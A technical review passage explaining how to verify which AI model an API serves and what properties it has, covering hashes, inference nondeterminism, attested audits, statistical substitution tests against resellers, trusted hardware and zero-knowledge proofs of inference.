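# Verifying the identity and properties of AI models: API audits, zero-knowledge proofs and model fingerprints

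## What it means to verify an AI model

Verifying an AI model means checking a claim about the model against evidence, so that people who rely on the claim don't have to simply trust whoever made it. A language model consists of an architecture, which specifies a series of calculations, and weights, which are numbers set during training and used in those calculations. The model processes and generates text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and one run of the calculations over a sequence of tokens is called a forward pass. Most people don't have the weights of the models they use. They send a prompt to a company's servers through an API (application programming interface) and receive text, with no proof of which weights produced it.

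Verifying a model's identity matters most when someone has tested the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions that bear on regulating AI, asks how anyone can check that the model version an auditor examined is the version the company deployed. The paper distinguishes verification from assessment. An assessor finds out something about a model, such as what data went into it, while a verifier tries to confirm or refute a specific claim, such as that a developer trained the model on a particular dataset.

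### Identity and property

The audit question mixes two kinds of claim. An identity claim says which weights are involved, for example that certain weights produced an answer or were derived from other weights. A property claim describes the model itself, such as its architecture, its training procedure, its score on a test, or how it behaves when someone asks for help with a crime. An audit report makes property claims, which are useful to a customer only if an identity claim is also true, namely that the customer's answers come from the model in the report.

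Reuel and colleagues sort their problems differently, by the part of the AI supply chain that someone wants to check, so both sorts of claim appear in several places. They put architecture, training procedures and performance metrics under "model properties". They put version tracking under "dynamic systems", since a product like ChatGPT combines several models and filters that keep changing. A public registry could record the changes, but they find it unclear what the registry should store or how anyone would check its entries. They name fingerprinting, which makes a model recognisable by some feature of its weights or behaviour, as one starting point. Proof-of-learning, which is evidence that a developer did the computation needed to train a given set of weights, has a separate entry, which raises the concern that other researchers have found ways to forge it with little computation. Zero-knowledge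 proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, appear under deployment, in the entry on verifiable audits. They could let a developer prove a test result, or prove that the weights now used to serve customers are the ones an auditor tested, while keeping those weights secret.

### What a hash settles

Cryptographers call the party that makes a claim and supplies evidence the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. Here the prover is usually the company that runs the model. The verifier may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, and what it can do depends on its access. With black-box access, it can send prompts and read answers. It can do more if it also sees the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. With full access, it can inspect and run the weights, but companies seldom give outsiders this access because of security and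 intellectual property concerns.

A prover can commit to a specific model without revealing its weights by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes what the weights are. This is usually done with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string and is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. If a company publishes the hash of its model on the day of an audit, anyone who receives a file of weights a year later can hash it and check whether it is the same file, bit for bit.

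The hash identifies a file, but it does not show that the file produced any particular answer. The company could publish the correct hash of its full model and serve customers a smaller one without their knowing. The verifier still lacks a link between the committed weights and the computation that produced the answer.

Hashes are also too strict for some purposes. Companies routinely quantize their models, which means storing or computing the numbers at lower precision to save memory and money. Quantizing a model, or training it for one more step, gives its file an entirely different hash, even if the model behaves almost as before. A hash therefore cannot show that one model descends from another.

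### Why a rerun may not match

An obvious remedy is to give a trusted verifier the committed weights and let it repeat the calculation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists what the two sides would have to agree on: the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the settings for choosing among likely tokens, and the random seed used in that choice. Even with all of these fixed, the same prompt often gives different answers.

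The order in which a computer adds these numbers can change the sum, because it stores them in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent, and rounds after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The article also reports that adding eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

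Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of additions varies between runs of the same model mainly because batch size varies. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which concerns a widely used program for serving models, also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of the problem. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is mostly not the cause. The forward pass of a language model typically contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, and the same matrix multiplication, repeated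 a thousand times on one GPU, gives identical bits every time.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights. It used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so chance should play no part. The runs gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference is enough to change the rest of the text.

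Engineers can remove this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 after some tuning. SGLang, the serving program, has since adopted the approach. Karvonen and colleagues agree that it makes checking simple, because the verifier can rerun the model once and look for an exact match, but only while the model, the software and the type of chip all stay the same. Providers run different GPUs and their own custom code, so even honest providers' answers differ slightly. A verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a dishonest provider can try to stay within that tolerance.

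### Proving a property

Claims about a model's properties raise a different difficulty because tests cover only a sample of possible inputs. A model that behaves well on 10,000 prompts may behave badly on the next one. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a system can, or cannot, respond in a certain way to any input in a stated set. Researchers have used it on neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For advanced AI models, Reuel and colleagues called it "largely untested", even for a verifier with full access, and noted that many of the methods become prohibitively complex at the scale of current systems.

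Part of the reason is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model must in the worst case try every input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. The alternative, using the weights to reason about whole sets of inputs at once, works on small networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the benchmarks in the field's annual contest are still mostly small vision and control networks, and they describe the general problem as open. Because of rounding, an input that only just breaks a rule on one machine may satisfy it on another, so the organisers had to pick one software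 version to settle such cases.

Guarantees that cover every input in a set are even less developed for language models. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds how much the output of a single attention head can change when its inputs change. Attention heads are the components that let a model combine information from different tokens. The bounds are typically four to twenty times tighter than those of standard methods, but the paper tests them on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, and the method treats each head separately. The paper also proves that finding the exact worst case is in general NP-hard, even with only two tokens, which means that no efficient method is known.

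Recent progress has come mainly from narrower questions. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes proven bounds on the probability that a model will give an acceptable reply to a single prompt, whereas sampling would give only an estimate. Every possible reply is a path through a branching tree of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. The program repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished path. When a reply is complete, a separate checker decides whether it obeys a given rule, such as containing no toxic language. If the replies that have passed so far have a total probability of 60% and those that have failed have a total of 15%, the true chance of an acceptable reply is between 60% and 85%. More searching narrows this range.

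Wadhwa and colleagues tested this method on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. They placed each prompt in a context designed to provoke bad behaviour, and each took about two minutes to check. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable reply was provably below 90%, and safe if it was provably at least 90%. On toxicity, Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 prompts and safe on one, with 20 undecided, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that proves only a minimum probability of harm, so it can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but cannot show that it is safe.

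"Largely untested" is out of date for questions about one prompt at a time, but it is still fair for the stronger claim that a large model will never do something, whatever the prompt. Even the single-prompt results cover only replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens at one sampling temperature, and they depend on how accurately the checker applies the rule. None of this work deals with claims about architecture or training procedure.

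BEAVER also needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models and developers who examine their own models. Its bounds hold for the weights examined. Someone who downloads those weights can recompute the result, but an API customer would still need to verify that the API serves the same weights.

### Certificates for the audit and for each answer

Reuel and colleagues sketch a scheme that would join the two kinds of claim. Several technologies could support it, and they describe it using secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement about the code and data they run. The developer loads its whole system into a cluster of enclaves, including the steps that process prompts and answers, and an auditor studies it there. After the audit, the enclaves issue a certificate of exactly what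 the auditor examined, and a public registry stores it. Later, a customer who uses the system can request a certificate with each answer and compare it with the one in the registry. If the developer has changed anything since the audit, the two will not match. This supplies the link that a bare hash lacks, because the machine that computes the answer also certifies what it was running.

They list several obstacles:

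- Developers may change their systems more often than auditors can audit them, and any change breaks the match.
- All evaluation and all use must happen inside enclaves, at a computing cost that would limit the scheme to a few critical systems.
- Customers need to see the result without effort, much as a browser warns about a website that lacks a valid security certificate.
- It is unclear how well the scheme would stop an auditor from stealing the weights.

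Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version, described in *Attestable Audits*. Their enclave runs the audit and signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data. A public log stores the statement. When a customer later sends a prompt, an enclave checks that the loaded model has the logged hash and returns the answer with a signed record linking the model, prompt, answer and audit score. So there is a technical way to verify an audit, at least for a small model and for people willing to trust the hardware maker.

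The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to 4 bits, on CPUs because the enclaves did not work with GPUs. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model at higher precision on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The same CPUs cost $2.61 without an enclave, so running without a GPU raised the cost about 22-fold and the enclave roughly doubled it. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

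A subtler problem arises with models too large for the enclave. A provider may audit a quantized version that fits and deploy the original, with a certificate that the quantized version was made from it. The certificate does not prove that the audit score holds for the original. In their own tests, the quantized model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice exam and the GPU version scored 58.9%, a difference they attribute to precision and context size.

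*Attestable Audit* (2026) extends the idea to certificates which show that a running program was built from the same source code that an audit tool checked, without disclosing the code. Commercial services have not adopted these methods. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services and found no certificate for customers that ties each answer to its prompt, the weights and the enclave. On Ansari's scale, such certificates are roughly five to ten years away. Three of the four companies offer tools for evaluating models, but the results carry no cryptographic signature, so their products do not provide even the first of the two certificates.

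## Checking whether an API serves the advertised model

The big AI companies don't certify which model wrote each answer, so customers who want to know have to infer it from the answers. This matters most for people who buy access through resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it, and don't document where they send customers' requests. The researchers found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences and journals.

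They audited three of the services in depth between September and December 2025. Each service sold the same eight models, so the audit covered 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model sold by one service. The main tool was LLMmap, which sends crafted questions to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers most similar to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

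The team also gave exam questions to the official and shadow endpoints. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services.

Zhang and colleagues take a lower score to show only that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one. They treat a fingerprint match with a specific other model as evidence of substitution, but not as proof, because fingerprinting is probabilistic. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its own fingerprint at all three services, so the collapse in its MedQA score probably wasn't due to a different model. The cause is unknown, but the researchers guess that the services ran the real model and cut its reasoning short to save money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on auditing resellers, notes that a reseller that bills by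 the token makes no extra profit from reduced reasoning, which casts doubt on that guess.

Some of the eleven mismatches are doubtful too. An endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A reseller probably wouldn't save money by serving the more expensive model, so LLMmap may have misidentified these two. When the team tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, it wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions, but that test included neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-5-mini.

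### Honest reasons for a difference

Endpoints for the same model can also differ without any deception. Karvonen and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. Moonshot AI checked how its open-weight model Kimi K2 called tools (outside programs such as a calendar or a search engine) when other companies served it. At some companies, the tool-call statistics were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. Separately, a bug kept Anthropic's own service from choosing the most probable tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Nobody noticed the bug for weeks. Customers would want to know about such faults, but neither case shows that anyone swapped the model.

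Judging a test for substitution requires knowing its false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags an honest provider, and its power, which is how often it flags a dishonest one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a standard statistical one: could two sets of answers have come from the same source? The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and calculates

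MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, E is the average over many pairs, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets come from the same distribution, answers agree across the sets as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set a threshold, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The API fails if the original result is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. Of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, 11 failed this test.

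*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only one answer from the API for each prompt. The auditor generates about 100 more answers with a trusted copy of the advertised model, then scores every answer by how highly the trusted copy ranked its tokens. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land in any position when the answers are sorted by score. If its positions cluster over many prompts, the API is probably running something else.

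The weakness of both tests is that they compare the API with only one reference set-up. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five open-weight models with unchanged weights and varied only the system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before the customer's message, so every alarm was false. Model equality testing gave a false alarm in 10 of 15 trials, and the rank-based test in 8. A system prompt of a single space made three of the five models fail model equality testing. Changes like this are common in practice. The team checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, and 44% reported token counts that didn't fit the model's official prompt format.

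If the auditor loosens the test to allow for this, it misses small substitutions. Quantized copies are the hardest to catch because they write almost the same text as the original. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, but accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Cai, Shi and colleagues also tried model equality testing on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, mixing in answers from a quantized copy. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one.

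### Counting surprising answers

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *API-TAIL* that an honest provider may run a model in many ways. It can change the temperature, which controls how evenly the model chooses among likely and unlikely tokens. It can also cut off the least likely tokens, penalise repetition or add a system prompt. Such choices tend to raise or lower the probability that the claimed model assigns to the whole batch of answers. By contrast, a provider that sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model produces a few answers that stand out from the rest.

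The auditor needs only the returned text and a local copy of the claimed model. For each token, the local copy gives a surprisal, which is high if it thought the token improbable. It also gives the average surprisal to expect at that point, and the variance. The score for an answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ the expected surprisal and σₜ² its variance. Suppose an answer should have a total surprisal of about 40, with a standard deviation of 5, and actually has 58. Its z is 18/5, or 3.6.

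These numbers all depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know. The program tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the batch's z scores add up to nearly zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3. If z followed a normal distribution, only about one honest answer in 740 would score that high, but in real settings z doesn't follow one exactly. So the auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations, simulates many audits of each, and finds the count that 95% of each configuration's audits don't exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold.

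In an audit of 200 requests where the provider substitutes 10%, an average of 20 answers come from the cheaper model. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the threshold was 7, so the auditor needs at least eight surprising answers to flag the provider. If no answer from the advertised model scores above 3, at least eight of the 20 substituted answers must. When the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, only a third of the simulated audits flagged the provider. With 400 requests, and so about 40 substituted answers, power rose to 62%.

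The table below shows the results for the main substitutes, with 200 requests and 10% substituted. The last column gives the worst result among the providers that the researchers classed as honest.

| Claimed model | Longest answer | Substitute | Threshold | Power | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | 7 | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | 5 | 69% | 0.2% |
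| Gemma-4-31B | 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B | 8 | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 400 tokens | Gemma-4-26B | 5 | 100% | 6.9% |

Across all 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length, the test's median power was 99%, and its power was at least 69% in 13 of them. It easily caught models from a different family. But when Qwen3.6-27B came from its developer's own platform and gave long answers, Mei and colleagues found that power was 0% at a substitution rate of 10%, and never above 7% even at a rate of 25% with 400 requests. For the same release from another provider, power was 69%, as shown in the table. The test's power therefore depends on how the substitute is served as well as on which model it is, so an auditor can't know the power in advance.

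The choice of honest configurations matters just as much. When the researchers left out configurations with repetition and presence penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits. Even with the full set, one provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The set includes quantized versions of the model, so the test accepts quantization by design, and a customer who objects to quantization needs another method.

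A company, TokenRhythm Technologies, wrote the paper. Its researchers gave model equality testing and the rank-based test the same honest configurations and the same rule for setting thresholds, and both had zero power against 10% substitution on short answers. The researchers had to adapt both tests for the comparison, though they fixed the thresholds before scoring any API answers. They could not confirm that their 26 honest endpoints were honest, and relied on the providers' documentation and a short probe. They simulated dishonest providers by mixing a substitute's answers with locally generated ones. I would put more weight on the argument about varied settings, which the system-prompt experiment supports independently, than on the exact ranking of the tests.

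### Tool choices and single words

API-TAIL and the rank-based test require the weights of the claimed model, so they cannot check closed models such as GPT-5. Model equality testing needs only sample answers, so Zhang and colleagues could also run it on the shadow endpoints, with the official APIs as the reference. Wang and colleagues can also use an official API as the reference, but they compare the model's choice of tools instead of its text. Their test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and a system prompt seldom changes them. The auditor uses 20 such tasks, runs each 50 times, and measures the squared distance between the tool frequencies of the tested API and those of the reference. The auditor then reshuffles the answers to see how large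 that distance could be by chance.

The test told apart all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models, and in the system-prompt experiment it raised one false alarm in 15 trials. It is much less sensitive to partial substitution. When half the answers came from the genuine model and half from a smaller model in the same family, the endpoint still passed in both cases the team tried. On nine real OpenRouter endpoints, the tool test accepted seven, the rank-based test two and model equality testing one, but nobody outside those providers knows which verdicts were right.

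*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses even less text. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages and compared how often each answer came up. At the threshold where false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. A smaller audit of 240 one-word answers had an error rate of 9.5% and cost at most a few cents.

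Those rates come from comparing two halves of the same model's answers, and the method did worse when the reference came from a different provider. In 10 of 34 cases, two providers' versions of the same model differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as possible innocent causes. A provider may also treat audit queries differently from ordinary ones, and Zhu and colleagues had not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works.

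### Replaying an answer with a shared seed

A provider that is willing to cooperate can make checking much more precise. To choose a token, a common type of serving software takes the model's raw score for each candidate, adds a random number multiplied by the temperature, and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed. In Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, the provider and the verifier use the same seed, so the verifier can work out which token should have won. It feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one forward pass and gives each token the score

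δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

Here c is the token in the provider's answer, v is the token the verifier would have chosen, ℓ is the raw score, T is the temperature and g is the random number. If c and v are the same, δ is zero. If the verifier's total is 14.02 for its own token and 14.00 for the provider's, δ is 0.02, which rounding could explain. The verifier caps very large values of δ and averages the rest over many tokens.

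More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest set-ups. A 4-bit quantized copy disagreed more often and by larger amounts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of three models tested, 300 tokens were enough to detect the copy with an AUC of 0.9993, meaning that a batch from it had a higher average disagreement than an honest batch 99.93% of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect. With a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, the AUC was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens, because honest providers with different GPUs already varied by a similar amount.

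The verifier needs the model's weights, so the method suits open-weight models, companies that check their own servers, and auditors with full access. The verifier also needs to know how the provider draws its random numbers. Greedy decoding needs no seed, and the researchers used it to check five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq and Silicon Flow scored close to the advertised model. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap.

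With Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, the provider must send a compressed record of the model's internal values along with the text. The verifier computes the same record and measures the distance between the two. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, and no shared seed is needed. However, a provider could compute the record for text from any source, so it shows only that the right model could have processed the text. A provider that cheats to save money would gain little from this, since it would still have to run the full model.

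### Trusted hardware

In the abstract of a later version of their paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and argue for trusted execution environments. This seems too sweeping now that a text-only test detects most swaps between open-weight models, and Token-DiFR can detect quantization when the provider shares its seed. Their claim is fairer when a customer has only text and suspects the provider is serving a quantized copy.

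Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a model by running Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, a loss of 2.9%. With a single request the loss was 15.4%, and the first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. This is a far smaller slowdown than that of the CPU-only enclaves in *Attestable Audits*, though the trial covered one small model on one GPU, and the largest models need many GPUs.

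The customer has to trust the chip makers instead of the provider's word. The design combines a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with Nvidia's protection for the GPU. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the operating system's core, and a small program then checks the disk that holds everything else. The program that runs the model checks the hash of the weights when it loads them, and it must be open source so that outsiders can confirm what it does.

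Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open-weight model. A proprietary model's weights can stay secret, but then the customer learns only that the model's name always refers to the same weights.

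## Proving that a committed model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check an answer without trusting the chip makers or seeing the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, runs the model, and sends the customer a proof that the answer came from running the model with those weights on the customer's prompt. Anyone can check the proof later. Researchers call this zkML, short for zero-knowledge machine learning.

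### Checking a product without repeating it

A forward pass is mostly matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less computation than calculating it. Suppose A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and a prover claims that AB is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and computes Br = (17, 23) and then A(Br) = (63, 143). Cr is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the prover had changed the 19 to 20, Cr would start with 64 and the check would fail. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method of multiplying them takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes three million.

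The prover must fix C before it learns r. A prover that knew r would be (1, 2) could replace the top row of C with (21, 21) and still get 63. If the verifier draws the entries of r afterwards, at random from a huge range of numbers, a wrong product has almost no chance of passing.

The verifier still has to read all three matrices, though, and a customer doesn't have the weights. A protocol called sum-check removes this requirement. It applies to sums, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum: 19 is 1×5 + 2×7. The prover first turns each pair of numbers into a straight line. The line a(x) = 1 + x gives 1 and 2 at x = 0 and x = 1, and b(x) = 5 + 2x gives 5 and 7. Then:

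1. The prover sends the product of the two lines, g(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
3. The verifier picks a random x, say 3, and works out that g(3) = 44.
4. The prover reveals that a(3) = 4 and b(3) = 11, with evidence that these values fit what it committed to. The verifier checks that 4×11 = 44.

A prover that claims 20 has to send a different polynomial, such as 5 + 8x + 2x², which gives 47 at x = 3. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so checking a random x almost always reveals the false claim. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so 4,096 terms take only 12.

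### From one product to a whole model

Because these protocols need exact arithmetic, the developer first converts the model to one that uses only integers. The proof system calculates modulo a prime number, so totals wrap round like hours on a clock. Its designers have to bound every quantity, or a prover could use a false value that wraps round to the right one.

The developer commits to the integer weights once. For each request, the prover runs the model, records every intermediate value and commits to those values too. The prover then works backwards from the last layer, where sum-check ends with a claim about that layer's inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the process repeats until the claim is about the prompt, which the verifier already has.

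Some steps are not sums of products, such as rounding and computing the exponentials that help turn scores into probabilities. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table that lists each allowed input with its correct output, and a lookup argument proves that every pair the prover used is in the table. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that uses a table of 67 million rows and makes about 108 billion lookups to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's computation for 4,096 tokens.

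So far the verifier has had to send random challenges. The prover can instead compute each challenge as a hash of everything it has sent up to that point. This makes the proof non-interactive, so it becomes a single file that anyone can check. The prover can't choose a convenient challenge directly, because changing its earlier messages changes the hash.

Sum-check alone leaks some information about the weights, because values such as a(3) depend on them. A zero-knowledge system hides these values behind random masks. Sable doesn't do this yet, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models for now.

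### The cost of proving

zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, prove all the tokens of a generated reply. As with Token-DiFR, a single pass over the finished text covers every token, so the prover doesn't need a separate proof for each one. DeepProve handled 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Gemma 3, and its proofs took 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. These are tiny models, with 124 million and 270 million parameters, and the system ran on CPUs.

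Two newer systems work at a much larger scale. Sable produces proofs for models with about 30 billion parameters on one GPU. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, rather than Anthropic's own Claude. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. About 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active for any one token.

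Solberg compares the systems by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and active parameters:

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Picoseconds per active parameter and token | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 0.75 | No |
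| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B (3.3 billion active) | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 | Yes |

The GPU time needed for a proof has fallen about fiftyfold in two years, partly because GPUs are faster. At 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 56 GPU-seconds per 1,000 tokens, if proving time scales linearly. The start-up Attestable reported similar efficiency in August 2026. Xia and colleagues list its speed as 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100, or roughly 0.6 picoseconds on the same measure. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls these alpha results.

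Ordinary inference still takes far less computing time. Proving Qwen2.5-32B's work with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running a standard 8-bit version. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times per GPU, or 94 at the heaviest load tested. A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check on a CPU.

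FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second counts all the tokens in the text, but Solberg notes that by default each proof checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard than whether the model would have ranked it first. The speed also depends on proving 24 requests together. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it drops to 17 tokens a second for a single request, so one proof takes about a minute.

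Some widely repeated estimates of how long these proofs take are much too high. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) estimate in *TOPLOC* that for 2,000 tokens, zkLLM would take 23 days to generate a proof and 18 days to validate it. They seem to have multiplied two of zkLLM's timings, 986 seconds and 803 seconds, by 2,000. But the 986 seconds is the time to commit to the weights, which happens once per model, and the 803 seconds is the time to generate a proof for 2,048 tokens. Together, these steps take about half an hour. Validation took 2.36 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

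The more general objection is that the overhead makes proofs impractical for large models. Pal, Zahran and colleagues called them infeasible at that scale in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), and Lim and Yong wrote in *Seal, Then Sample* (September 2026) that proofs need orders of magnitude more computing and memory than ordinary inference. FlashProve has since shown that proofs are feasible for a model with 400 billion parameters. The overhead is now one to two orders of magnitude. A busy service still can't prove every answer, because the provider would need 50 to 100 times as many GPUs, but proofs remain an option for an audit or for a few very important answers.

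A customer can avoid most of this overhead by taking part in the computation. *Maverick* (2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, describes a protocol in which the server only runs ordinary inference. The customer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data for Llama 4, including random projections of the weights, and uses them to check the server's matrix products. But the customer has to take part while the model runs, whereas anyone can check a FlashProve proof afterwards.

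### The price of exact arithmetic

A proof applies to the integer version of the model, which doesn't always behave like the original. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version ranks a different next token first than the 16-bit model does at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable the figure is 13.7%, but test scores change less, with Qwen2.5-32B falling from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

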